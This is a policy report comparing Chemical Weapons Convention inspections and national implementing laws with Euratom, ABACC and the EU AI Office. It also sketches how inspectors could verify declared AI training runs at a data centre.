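The inspectors finish at 5 p.m. on Friday and have until 5 p.m. on Saturday to go through their preliminary findings with the escorts and the company. In Britain, the company can point out errors and business secrets in the draft, and it has to agree to the findings' confidentiality grade. The lead inspector signs the findings and the escort leader countersigns, but her signature shows only that she has taken note of the contents. Before the inspectors leave, the escorts check that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives and are not taking any documents without the company's consent.

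The inspectors have ten days after the inspection to prepare the final report. The state can add comments, and the report and comments must reach the Director-General within 30 days of the inspection. UKNA describes three markings that the OPCW uses for problems:

- "Gather further information" covers small differences, such as a wrong address, which the company usually corrects in its next declaration.
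- "Issue requiring further attention" covers serious errors, such as an undeclared plant or a badly wrong production figure. The state may have to correct and resubmit its declaration.
- "Uncertainty" means that the inspectors could not confirm compliance, because records were missing or they did not get enough access.

The OPCW very rarely records an uncertainty. Britain receives about ten inspections a year and reports that most leave no unresolved issues.

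### Helping the inspectors and protecting the company

NACWC gives Indian escort officers five functions. Three mainly help the inspectors: making sure the inspection runs smoothly, arranging transport and customs clearance, and clearing up the inspectors' doubts. The other two restrict the inspectors by keeping the inspection within its mandate and protecting the company's confidential information and interests.

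The escorts' duties to protect the company's secrets and to help the inspectors conflict less often than one might expect. A company that trusts the escorts to protect its recipes has less reason to hide its records. The government also has a reason to help the inspectors complete their report, because it wants a clean one. Since the escorts know both the treaty and the plant, they can find compromises that neither the company nor the inspectors would have proposed.

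In the United States, the leader of the Host Team decides whether a request for access is reasonable and within the scope of the inspection, even though the leader represents one of the parties. The Bureau of Industry and Security also suggests protecting secrets in ways that inspectors may never notice, such as planning a route that avoids sensitive areas, or leaving equipment where it is and not drawing attention to it. British officials are more wary and tell companies to use managed access sparingly, because using it routinely makes inspectors suspicious and leads to more questions.

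An inspector who sees a covered machine at least knows there is something to ask about. If the route bypasses a building, the report may not mention it. The treaty's main safeguard is to record what inspectors were refused, which works only if they knew to ask. Escorts could exploit this weakness to obstruct an inspection, but it exists even when they chose the route for an innocent reason.

### An imagined inspection of an AI data centre

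Suppose that states have agreed to declare every large training run, and that one of them has declared a run at a commercial data centre with 50,000 AI chips. Inspectors come to check the declaration. The technical details of this example draw on three published studies of how states could verify AI agreements.

Forty-eight hours' notice is reasonable for a chemical plant, because cleaning a chemical out of reactors, pipes and drains takes time, and a sample may still reveal it. A data-centre operator could stop a training run and delete its logs in minutes, but it could not easily remove thousands of chips in two days. Inspectors could therefore give two days' notice of a chip count, but evidence of what the chips had been doing would have to be secured before anyone announced a visit.

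Recording would need to continue between inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed, which needs no new technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes power sensors and devices that intercept the data passing between chips. As a simpler precaution, the operator could send the national authority and the inspectorate a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the log. The code would expose later tampering without revealing the log's contents, but it would not expose a log that was false from the start.

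As under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host government could vet the list of inspectors well in advance, but it would probably not give foreign inspectors access to classified work. A data centre might run jobs for the defence ministry alongside commercial ones, so the escort team would include people with security clearances. The escorts might be an official from the national authority, a data-centre engineer and a security officer. The security officer could enter the ministry's section first, have the screens switched off, and then let an inspector count the racks from the doorway.

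*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to cover it. What a state reveals to prove its compliance may also make it less secure, a problem the paper calls the transparency-security tradeoff. An escort can ease this problem when inspectors visit one room for an afternoon, but doing so would be much harder for a monitoring device that stays in the building all year.

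At the airport, a technical adviser can match a gas analyser's serial number against a list, but he cannot tell by looking at a network device whether somebody has hidden a way to copy data from it. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet such devices. This could take months, so the equipment would have to be in place long before the visit, under something like a facility agreement. When the inspectors arrived, they and the escorts would check together that nobody had broken its seals.

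After a briefing and a tour, the inspectors would try to account for the work the chips had done, much as inspectors at a chemical plant account for tonnes of material. Scher and Thiergart describe a version of this called compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips have been doing and tries to show that the unaccounted time is too short for a forbidden run.

Over 90 days, 50,000 chips provide 4.5 million chip-days. Suppose the declared training run used 30,000 chips for 60 days, or 1.8 million chip-days, running finished models for customers used another 1.8 million, and repairs and idle time accounted for 400,000. That leaves 500,000 chip-days unexplained. If the treaty counts any run above 400,000 chip-days as large, the gap could conceal one, and the operator would need to explain it.

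If the limit is 600,000 chip-days, the data centre passes when checked on its own. But two data centres with the same gap would have a million unexplained chip-days between them, enough for a run split across both. A national authority with returns from every operator in the country could add up the gaps, which inspectors at a single site could not do.

The operator would keep the logs, and the inspectors would read them on the operator's machines, with customers' names hidden where they were not relevant. The escorts would receive copies of any data the inspectors took away. To check the logs, the inspectors could choose some of the declared jobs and have them rerun in a data centre that all sides trusted not to leak the code. Scher and Thiergart call such a shared facility "a tall order", and building one would be a job for governments rather than an escort team.

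Inspectors might also want to test the trained model, for example to see whether it can help someone make a weapon. The model's weights would be the most valuable thing in the building, and a copy would fit on portable drives. The sampling rules for chemical weapons inspections suggest a way to handle them. Company staff would load the model while inspectors and escorts watched, the test would run on site, and the inspectors would receive only an agreed result, such as whether the model scored above a danger level.

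Inspectors would need to know they were testing the same model the company had trained or was offering to customers. Scher and Thiergart suggest running it in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps the data hidden from them. They add that existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined government. Until they are, it makes sense for a company to want its own staff to handle the weights and for inspectors to watch closely.

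Baker and colleagues include staff interviews and whistleblower programmes among their six ways of checking compliance, partly because neither needs new technology. Copying the chemical rules would weaken the interviews, because an engineer who knows about an undeclared run is unlikely to mention it in front of a government official, especially if the government ordered the run. An AI treaty could let inspectors speak to employees without an official in the room, but with a lawyer present to stop employees revealing trade secrets.

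The inspectors could report a chip count within 24 hours, but re-running a sample of jobs might take weeks, so the preliminary findings would have to list the unfinished checks, as inspectors at a chemical plant list the samples they are taking away. The three markings that the OPCW uses for findings would suit AI inspections fairly well. A few misplaced chips would be marked as needing further information, an undeclared run as an issue requiring attention, and a refusal to show the logs as an uncertainty.

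Much of this visit is not yet possible. Baker and colleagues write that states will probably be able to evade chip monitoring until much more research is done. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Inspectors arriving today could count chips, install cameras, read logs and interview staff, but they would rely heavily on escorts to explain what they saw and would have few independent ways to check the explanations.

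## How unevenly have states built national authorities, and what did that cost?

Almost every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has a National Authority, but about a third lack some or all of the laws such an office needs. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), all of the 193 parties except Somalia had designated or set up a National Authority by 31 July 2025, but only 130 had laws covering the minimum that the OPCW expects of every member. A state can create a National Authority by naming an official in its foreign ministry, but a law has to get through parliament.

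### What the OPCW counts

The OPCW calls its minimum the initial measures. They apply even to a state that has never had chemical weapons and has no chemical plants to declare:

- definitions of terms such as "chemical weapon" and "precursor"
- controls on toxic and scheduled chemicals, including reporting of imports and exports
- a ban on the activities the treaty forbids
- penalties for breaking the ban
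- criminal law that also covers the state's nationals abroad
- a legal basis for ministries to issue detailed regulations
- a National Authority

States with declarable plants need further laws, known as additional measures. These laws make companies report their production, require a licence to make Schedule 1 chemicals, let inspectors in, oblige plant staff to help them, and protect confidential information.

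| What states report having | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any implementing legislation | 142 | 166 |
| Laws covering all initial measures | 107 | 130 |
| Full rules for reporting Schedule 2 imports and exports | 98 | 133 |
| Full rules for reporting Schedule 2 production | 95 | 118 |
| Full legal powers for inspector access | 95 | 118 |
| Full protection for confidential information | 94 | 127 |

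The 2013 figures cover 189 states and the 2025 figures cover 193, so new members account for little of the improvement. Since 2013 the number of states with complete initial measures has grown by just under two a year, most recently with the addition of the Philippines and Samoa. At that pace, the remaining 63 states would need more than 30 years to complete theirs.

Full powers for inspector access cover both routine visits to declared plants and challenge inspections, which can take place at any site. Twelve states report only partial powers. If a plant manager refused to let inspectors in, officials in the 75 states without full powers might have an incomplete law to rely on, or none. Many of these states have no plants that the OPCW would visit routinely, but any member can be the target of a challenge inspection.

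### Where the gaps are

The OPCW breaks its figures down by United Nations regional group. The Asian group includes the Gulf states and the Pacific islands, and the Western group includes the United States, Canada and Australia. The last column shows how many states have written a 2020 change to the treaty's list of chemicals into domestic law.

| Region | Members | All initial measures | Some | No reported law | 2020 change in force |
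|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 52 | 25 | 11 | 16 | 13 |
| Asia | 56 | 38 | 11 | 7 | 19 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 18 | 11 | 4 | 17 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 26 | 3 | 0 | 21 |

More than half of the states with no reported law are in Africa, but poverty explains only part of the pattern. Burundi and the Central African Republic report complete initial measures, while Iceland, Andorra and San Marino do not. The OPCW attributes the gaps in those three European states to other laws taking priority.

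### How reliable the figures are

The figures depend on what governments report about themselves. In March 2025 the Technical Secretariat sent every member a diplomatic note with two forms, one for each set of measures, and 136 replied. This was the second-highest response ever, after 140 in 2024. In 2014 and 2015 only 53 replied each year.

When a state does not answer, the OPCW generally keeps that state's previous status. Niue and Kiribati count as having complete initial measures, although neither has sent the OPCW an update since 2010. The OPCW agreed on its present criteria in 2013, so it must have applied them to older information. Equatorial Guinea counts as having a bill in preparation based on an update from 2007.

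The replies can also contradict earlier ones. Some states reported fewer laws in 2025 than they had before, and several corrected their answers after the Secretariat queried them. The OPCW's own count of states reporting full rules for initial industry declarations also fell, from 177 in 2013 to 159 in 2025. Eighteen states are unlikely to have repealed such rules, so the 2013 figure may have counted something broader.

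Some of the 27 states with no reported law told the OPCW they had none, but others sent no information, so the number without a law could be lower than 27. Fewer than 130 states could have working laws, because that count is based on what the laws cover, not on how often officials apply them. The OPCW reads the laws it receives, but only 159 states have sent it any text, at least seven fewer than the number that say they have legislation.

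### The action plan and the annual reports

In October 2003 the Conference of the States Parties, the yearly meeting of all CWC members, adopted an action plan on Article VII. The conference gave members until its November 2005 session to pass the necessary laws, and asked them to send the OPCW the full texts. It had to return to the subject in 2004, 2005, 2007 and 2008. In 2013, eight years after the deadline, 47 states still had no reported legislation.

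In December 2009 the conference asked for yearly reports on members' progress. It urged states without a National Authority to set one up, and all states to keep the OPCW informed as they passed new laws. In 2013 the members replaced the reporting criteria, which they considered obsolete and ineffective. The new criteria separated the laws that every state needs from those that only states with declarable industry need. This made the reports fairer to small states, and the Secretariat could see more precisely what kind of legal help to offer each one.

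The annual report lists every member's status by name, so a government that does nothing appears in the same category every year. Embarrassment may have prompted some governments to act, but new laws have passed slowly but steadily since 2013, which suggests that it is a weak incentive for the rest.

### Why the laws stall

Of the 27 states with no reported law, all but Eritrea and Papua New Guinea have told the OPCW about a draft. Most of these governments have therefore at least started, but they struggle to get a bill from a ministry to a vote. Some bills have been stuck for years. The Gambia, Niger and Somalia have abandoned their old drafts and plan to start again.

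The causes the OPCW lists are fairly mundane. Governments have more urgent business, or an election brings in ministers who have never heard of the treaty. Ministries disagree about the bill or do not know who should move it forward. In several countries, the officials who worked on the bill leave and nobody has kept proper records, so their successors cannot continue the work. A few countries have nobody with the technical knowledge to write the bill.

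Poor coordination also affects countries that do pass laws. A customs ministry might issue new rules on chemical imports without telling the National Authority, which then cannot report them to the OPCW. Some states have told the OPCW that they lack a full picture of their own legislation on chemical weapons. Staff turnover and poor records also make it harder to fill in the OPCW's forms, which may be one reason only nine of the 27 states with no reported law replied in 2025.

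### Late and missing declarations

Late declarations are the easiest effect of this unevenness to measure. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) records that 90 states declared activities for 2024. Of these, 69 met the deadline of 31 March 2025 and 21 missed it. Belgium was one day late and Kuwait was a year late. For 2025, 66 states declared activities on time.

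These figures overstate how punctual some governments are, because the OPCW counts a declaration as on time if any part of it arrives by the deadline. Even so, punctuality has improved since the early years. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) shows that 48 states were late with their declarations for 2003 and eight for 2018. The number rose to 28 for 2019, whose declarations were due at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and was 20 for 2023.

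Missing laws may be partly to blame. Comparing the list of declarations for 2024 with the OPCW's table of national laws gives the following result:

| State of the law in July 2025 | States declaring activities for 2024 | Late |
|---|---|---|
| All initial measures | 77 | 15 (19%) |
| Some or no initial measures | 13 | 6 (46%) |

Thirteen states are too few to show whether missing laws cause late declarations, and a weak office could cause both. Denmark, Ireland and Singapore were late despite having complete initial measures, while Kenya and Libya declared on time with no reported law. A government can evidently collect some data without compelling anyone, at least from a few cooperative firms.

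Missing declarations are harder to interpret than late ones. By March 2026 another 11 states had told the OPCW that they had nothing to declare for 2024, and 92 had sent nothing. The treaty does not require a state with no declarable activities to say so, and most of the 92 probably had none. But the OPCW cannot tell whether officials in those states looked for declarable plants and found none, or never looked.

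The OPCW follows up when a state that used to declare activities stops doing so. It wrote to eight such states in the first five months of 2025, according to its status report (2025). A state that has never declared anything would not trigger this check. Tonga has yet to send even its initial declaration, which was due 30 days after it joined the treaty.

The OPCW has described the effect of delays on its work only cautiously. In a note on its encrypted system for declarations, the OPCW (2026) warns that sending classified papers by diplomatic pouch can make declarations late, which may affect how it evaluates them and plans inspections. The note gives no example of an inspection that went wrong for this reason.

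### The American delay

One of the most consequential gaps was in the United States, which had money, lawyers and one of the world's largest chemical industries. It passed its Act in 1998, more than a year after its first industry declarations were due, and issued the rules requiring companies to report even later. OPCW inspectors could not begin routine visits to American chemical companies until 2000.

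The OPCW chooses plants for routine inspection from those that states have declared. Because the United States had not declared its plants, routine industry inspections had to take place in other countries for about three years. Companies there opened their records and gave up staff time while their American competitors did neither. Other governments had good reason to object, especially since the United States had helped to write the rules. The lack of a US law also left far more industry uninspected than the same gap would have in a state with few chemical plants.

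The documented effects of the delay were three years without routine checks on American companies and an unequal burden on companies elsewhere. There is no evidence that an American company used the delay to make chemical weapons.

### What bad declarations could hide

*Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000), written for an OPCW seminar in Beijing, gives three hypothetical examples of the harm that late or inaccurate declarations could cause.

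In the first case, a company's declaration is incomplete, and inspectors notice that it does not match the plant. They may then need to enter other parts of the site, making the inspection more intrusive than if the declaration had been accurate.

The second example concerns mismatches between two states' figures for trade in Schedule 3 chemicals. If the returns are complete, a mismatch stands out and the OPCW has the capacity to follow it up. If many states file late or get their figures wrong, the OPCW will have so many mismatches that evidence of a real violation could be "lost in the noise". In this case everyone is harmed, because a state's careful return is of little use if its trading partner has sent nothing.

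Finally, Tanzman and Kellman write that an accused state can defend itself with its declarations if inspectors have checked them for years. If it has no such record, its accuser might ask for a challenge inspection.

A plant could also escape inspection. Suppose a firm makes 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year in a country with no law on declarations. The firm has no duty to report this, so its National Authority may never learn of it. The plant would then be missing from the country's declaration, and the OPCW could not select it for a routine visit. If the firm exports some of the chemical, the importing country's declaration may reveal the plant. If it sells everything at home, the OPCW would need a tip-off, or another state willing to request a challenge inspection.

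Under the treaty, inspectors cannot pick a plant site that has not been declared, but the OPCW's report on Article VII does not name a plant that escaped inspection this way. The closest example is Kuwait's declaration, which included Schedule 2 plant sites and reached the OPCW on 30 March 2026, a year after the deadline. If Kuwait had not declared the sites in earlier years, inspectors could not have picked them until the declaration arrived.

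### When the treaty changes but the law does not

In November 2019 the CWC's members added the Novichok nerve agents and other chemicals to Schedule 1. The change took effect for every member on 7 June 2020. Five years later, 82 states had it in force in their domestic law and another 12 were working on it. The remaining 99 had either not made the change or not told the OPCW about it.

The 99 states include the 27 with no reported law, which had nothing to amend, but the other 72 all have some legislation. In Eastern Europe, where every state has complete initial measures, only 12 of 23 had the change in force. The OPCW can therefore count a state's initial measures as complete even if its law uses an outdated list of chemicals.

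How a law refers to the list strongly affects how much a state must do when the treaty's annex changes. Some laws refer directly to the annex, so a change may apply at home without further action. Others reproduce the schedules in the statute, in regulations or in a national control list, which the state must amend each time.

If a state's statute still reproduces the old schedules, a research laboratory there that makes a few grams of a Novichok agent may not need a licence or have to file a return, so the government could fail to declare the work. An outdated list mainly weakens licensing and reporting, because making the agent as a weapon would still be a crime wherever national law copies the treaty's general ban, which covers any toxic chemical intended for that purpose.

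The list of chemicals had not changed since 1997, so states had little practice at updating their laws. An AI treaty would probably need to revise its thresholds much more often, as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If nearly 200 parliaments had to pass each revision, national laws would soon differ from the treaty and from each other. A law that applies whatever threshold the treaty currently sets would avoid most of this, though some constitutions may not let a parliament delegate that much power.

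### Do gaps matter where there is little industry?

Most of the chemical industry that the OPCW knows about is in countries with reasonably complete laws. For 2026, 37 states expected to have declarable activities at Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 plant sites, and all 37 have complete initial measures. Of the 63 states that have incomplete laws or have reported none, only 13 declared any activities for 2024. Kuwait was the only one of the 13 with Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 plant sites. Six of the 13, including Kuwait, sent updates on plants making other organic chemicals. Several of the rest reported only national trade figures.

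This makes the figure of 63 less alarming. A law on licensing Schedule 1 facilities would change little in Tuvalu, and its small civil service may have more useful work to do. But the argument is partly circular, because the OPCW relies on declarations to learn where industry is. Of the 27 states with no reported law, 25 submitted no declarations for 2024. They probably have little to declare, but nobody has had the legal power to make companies there report their activities.

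Criminal law matters even in states with no chemical industry. A small group can make a toxic chemical in a rented house, and smugglers can move precursors through a port in a country that makes none. In 2025, 150 states reported penalties covering all the treaty's main prohibitions, and 132 reported that their criminal law fully covered nationals abroad. Police in a state without such penalties could still charge a poisoner with murder, but they might find it harder to arrest someone who had bought the ingredients and not yet hurt anyone.

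The 27 states also include Libya and Syria, which both once had chemical weapons programmes. Their governments ran these programmes, so laws that make companies file returns would not have stopped them. Domestic law is most useful against private wrongdoing and careless reporting, and much less useful when the government enforcing it is breaking the treaty.

For AI, a treaty could reasonably begin with the few states that have frontier developers or very large data centres, since the lack of a law there would matter as much as the lack of an American law did in 1997. But the other states could not go 30 years without one, because a company can put a large data centre in a country that had none two years earlier, and a copied model can run wherever there are enough chips. A state with nothing to declare when it joined would need, at a minimum, a rule requiring anyone planning a large data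 centre to notify an office before building it.

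## What do regional bodies such as EURATOM, ABACC and the EU AI Office add?

A group of states can give one office powers that each state would otherwise have to write into its own law. European governments did this for civil nuclear material in the 1950s through EURATOM, and the EU has done it for general-purpose AI models through the AI Office, with full enforcement since August 2026. Argentina and Brazil's joint nuclear agency, ABACC, has far less power over companies, but it sends each country's experts to inspect the other's plants.

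EURATOM and ABACC work alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the inspectorate that checks whether states are keeping civil nuclear material out of weapons. These checks are called safeguards. The EU AI Office has no such global partner. Its record shows what a regional regulator can demand from AI companies, but only the nuclear cases provide evidence on how regional and global inspectors share their work.

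### Euratom's direct powers over companies

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), founded by a 1957 treaty, has the same members as the EU, and its inspectors are officials of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The safeguards chapter of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) requires the Commission to satisfy itself that users do not divert nuclear material from its declared use and that Euratom keeps its safeguards commitments to other countries and international organisations.

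The IAEA mainly checks whether civil material could have gone into a weapon, whereas Euratom checks whether the material is used as declared. Euratom's inspectors therefore also work throughout France's civil nuclear industry, even though France has nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA inspections only under a voluntary agreement.

A nuclear company in Europe reports directly to the European Commission and tells its own government what it has sent, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) a company reports to its national authority. The nuclear company has to describe the basic technical characteristics of its plant and keep operating records that allow the Commission to account for its nuclear material. A company that reprocesses spent fuel also needs the Commission's approval for its chemical methods.

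Suppose the Commission wants to send a Spanish inspector to a fuel factory in Germany. It must consult the German government before her first assignment in the country, but not before later ones. Once she shows a document proving her authority, she may see every place, record and employee connected with the nuclear material, at any time, as far as her checks require. Germany can ask for its own officials to accompany her, as CWC escorts would, but they must not delay her.

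If a German factory refuses entry to a Euratom inspector, the Commission applies for an order to the president of the EU's Court of Justice, who has three days to decide. When waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can order the inspection itself and seek the president's approval afterwards. The German authorities must then get the inspector inside. Euratom still relies on national officials to enforce access, but no single government can decide whether to seek or grant the order. For Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) inspections in the United States, American authorities make both decisions.

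The Commission can also punish a company that breaks the rules. The treaty lists four sanctions, in order of severity:

- a warning
- the loss of special benefits, such as financial or technical assistance
- up to four months under an outside administrator, whom the Commission and the company's government choose together
- the removal of some or all of the company's nuclear material

In 1990 the European Commission put part of Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a German fuel maker, under administration after the company had sent enriched uranium to the United States by mistake. The Commission's sanctions do not include fines, but it can withdraw a company's uranium, and a fuel maker cannot operate without it. An appeal to the Court of Justice suspends a sanction unless the Court orders otherwise. The Commission can also set a government a deadline for ending a breach, and take the government directly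 to the Court if it misses the deadline.

Euratom may not use these powers to check material intended for defence while a plant is specially processing it for that purpose, or after the armed forces have placed it in a military establishment under an operational plan.

### One rule for every member

Euratom can change its reporting rules for every member at once, because a European regulation applies in all of them without a vote in each parliament. Changes to the Chemical Weapons Convention's list of chemicals, by contrast, enter national law one country at a time.

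It did this most recently on 6 July 2025. According to the European Commission (2025), the new regulation reduces paperwork for users of small quantities and adds reporting templates for new types of plant, such as novel reactors and deep underground stores for spent fuel. It also requires designers of certain complex installations to plan for safeguards from the start, for example by leaving room for inspectors' cameras.

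The process was still slow. The previous regulation dated from 2005, and a 2022 evaluation found that it had become less effective as technology changed. The Commission proposed a replacement in December 2023, and the Council, where the member governments sit, approved it in February 2025. An AI regulator that needed three years to revise a threshold for training runs would fall several generations of models behind. A common rule for AI would avoid separate delays in 27 member states, but it would need a faster way to update technical details.

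### What national offices still do

National officials have less to do when companies report to the Commission. The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Factsheet* (2018), written while Britain was still a member, explains that Euratom's safeguards directorate served as the "State System of Accountancy and Control" for Britain and the other members. IAEA agreements require every state to have such a system for tracking its nuclear material, so Euratom was doing a large part of the job that a National Authority does under the CWC.

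Members have reacted to this differently. *Implementation of Safeguards Inspection Regimes in Euratom Member States* (Calvez, Bon Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed ten Euratom members and three other countries. Finland, Hungary, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Sweden had their own safeguards inspectors as well as Euratom's. Belgium, France, Ireland, Latvia and Slovenia had no dedicated team, only an office to help international inspectors and companies deal with each other.

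Euratom and the IAEA attended most inspections in the Euratom countries together. In some countries Euratom also represented the state in dealings with the IAEA while still drawing its own conclusions about the plant, so it was both host and inspector on the same visit. A CWC escort, by contrast, represents her government and does not write an inspection report of her own.

France was the exception, with around 300 inspections a year by Euratom alone and only about 20 that involved the IAEA. Without Euratom, French civil plants would have had very few international inspections. The survey's figures are rough because countries counted differently. Japan's answers suggested about 400 IAEA inspections a year, while the IAEA reported 279 there in 2019.

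Britain had to take the work back when it left the EU and Euratom. Its Office for Nuclear Regulation now helps operators prepare for IAEA visits and accompanies the inspectors where necessary. In the period covered by its 2025 safeguards report, the IAEA carried out 31 inspections at four British facilities.

### How Euratom and the IAEA stopped doing the same job twice

Euratom already had inspectors when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. The treaty required members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. In 1973, the Euratom states in that group signed an agreement with Euratom and the IAEA that required the two inspectorates to cooperate and avoid unnecessary duplication. Britain and France, which had nuclear weapons, made separate agreements with the IAEA, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation.

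For almost twenty years Euratom and the IAEA duplicated each other's work anyway, with both sending inspectors to the same plants at the same time. According to Thorstensen and Chitumbo's *Safeguards in the European Union*, Euratom's inspectors did the work at some plants while the IAEA's inspectors watched them, and at others the two formed a joint team.

Inspectorates measure effort in person-days, where one person-day is one inspector at a plant for one day. One factory making low-enriched uranium fuel took 450 IAEA person-days a year, and one making mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium, took 650. In 1990 the IAEA collected more than 300 samples for analysis in Euratom countries. Euratom probably collected at least as many and sent them to its own laboratories. Thorstensen and Chitumbo judge that half the combined total would have been enough. Each body was also developing its own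 video surveillance system.

In April 1992 Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, and António Cardoso e Cunha, the European commissioner responsible for Euratom, signed the New Partnership Approach. Its main principle was "one job, one person". If a seal needed checking, an inspector from one body would check it and both bodies would use the result. They would also share laboratories, train inspectors together and replace some visits with equipment.

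This was a problem for the IAEA, which also answered to governments outside Europe. A country such as Egypt had little reason to accept strict inspections at home if European officials could vouch for Germany. Blix told the IAEA's governing board in June 1992 that it would be unacceptable to hand the agency's work to its partner, and that the IAEA had to have all the information it needed and reach its own conclusions.

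The solution was to share the work while making the evidence hard to fake. At an ordinary power reactor, Euratom and the IAEA would both take part in a routine of one yearly check of the whole stock of nuclear material, with three shorter inspections in between. One inspector from either body could carry out each shorter inspection. A Euratom inspector could, for example, replace a camera watching the spent fuel without the IAEA sending its own inspector, because the IAEA could check afterwards that nobody had interfered with the recording. The camera unit was sealed and built to show signs of tampering, and another device recorded where it had been installed and removed. Staff from both bodies then reviewed the footage together in Luxembourg.

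The savings were large. At one German fuel factory, the IAEA's effort fell from 450 person-days a year to 65. In the Euratom states covered by the agreement, it fell from about 3,000 to about 1,200, although part of that drop came from the closure of two large plants. The IAEA used some of the saved time for its large new workload in the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union.

Thorstensen and Chitumbo were IAEA officials, and their figures measure how much work the agency saved, not whether inspectors became better or worse at catching a diversion. The two officials thought the IAEA could extend parts of the approach elsewhere only if the local partner had the technical ability. Euratom had more than 30 years of experience, its own laboratories and staff who could write reports to the IAEA's standard. A new regional office with a dozen employees could not offer the same help.

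### How Argentina and Brazil came to inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil had no common court or executive when they set up ABACC, and they had been rivals for most of their history. In the 1970s and 1980s each had an enrichment programme that it kept secret from the IAEA. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, so the same technology can make reactor fuel or, if taken further, bomb material. Neither country had joined the NPT, which both considered unfair to states without nuclear weapons. Military governments ruled both countries for much of this period, and each country worried about the other's intentions.

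Relations improved after civilian presidents took office in Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney visited each other's nuclear sites, including enrichment plants that had been secret a few years earlier. In 1991 their successors signed a treaty that limited nuclear energy to peaceful uses and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro.

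Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) describes ABACC's system as mutual inspection, in which Argentine inspectors check Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones. Most of them work regularly at nuclear institutions in their own country, and ABACC calls on them for particular missions. An Argentine inspector who has worked with nuclear fuel for twenty years knows what a Brazilian fuel plant should look like, and his government has an interest in hearing about anything unusual.

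ABACC deals with companies through their governments. A plant operator sends its nuclear material accounts to its national authority, which passes them on to ABACC. A commission of four people, two each from Argentina and Brazil, supervises the agency, so neither side can outvote the other. ABACC cannot fine an operator or take its uranium away. If its inspectors find a problem, the commission asks the government concerned to correct it. A serious breach would entitle the other country to suspend or end the treaty. That threat matters to neighbours that had only recently stopped suspecting each other when they signed the treaty, but it gives ABACC no way to penalise a company that files its accounts late.

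Argentina and Brazil also had to convince other countries that they were complying, since outsiders might suspect two friendly neighbours of overlooking each other's breaches. In December 1991 they signed an agreement with ABACC and the IAEA, which took effect in 1994. It resembles the Euratom agreement. The IAEA takes ABACC's findings into account but also makes its own measurements and observations, and the two agencies share the work where they can.

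Argentina and Brazil accepted each other's inspectors, and then the IAEA's, before Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. A regional arrangement between equals was apparently easier to defend at home than a treaty that gave five other countries the right to keep their bombs. The change to civilian government and the wider improvement in relations between the two countries explain the arrangement's success at least as much, and ABACC came at the end of that process.

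### The covered centrifuges at Resende

The hardest test of the four-party agreement came at an enrichment plant in Resende, Brazil. The plant separates uranium isotopes in fast-spinning cylinders called centrifuges, which the Brazilian navy had developed. Brazil hid the machines from inspectors behind panels. In 2004 the IAEA asked for a better view, and Brazil refused, saying it had to protect its technology from industrial espionage.

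An inspector at an enrichment plant needs to know how much uranium enters, how much leaves and how enriched it is. She can measure all of this without seeing a centrifuge. She also needs to rule out hidden pipes that carry material away, which is harder when panels cover the equipment. Seeing the centrifuges would help her estimate how much the plant could produce, but it might also show her how to build them.

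The two sides settled the dispute late in 2004. Brazil kept the centrifuges hidden, while inspectors gained a better view of the pipes, valves and connections around them. This was essentially the managed access that CWC escorts negotiate, but it took months rather than an afternoon and involved Brazil's most valuable nuclear technology.

The IAEA did not drop its request even though ABACC was present. ABACC could help work out a method that suited both sides, but the IAEA still had to see enough of the plant to satisfy itself. The settlement also shows that a regional body can do little to protect industrial secrets when its inspectors come from a rival's industry. An Argentine centrifuge engineer would have had the expertise to inspect Resende well, but that expertise would also have made Brazil especially reluctant to let the engineer near the machines.

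### What the EU AI Office can demand

The EU AI Office is a department of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind popular chatbots. The rules took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI products. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office instead oversees products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI systems built into the very large online platforms and search engines designated under the EU's Digital Services Act.

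Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the model's training content. The Act imposes further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations belongs in this category. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting that condition. It must also test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

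For a training run, the notification is the closest existing equivalent to a CWC declaration. The company sends it directly to the regional office, as a nuclear operator does with its reports under Euratom. The incident reports are already in use. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to its earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the Act.

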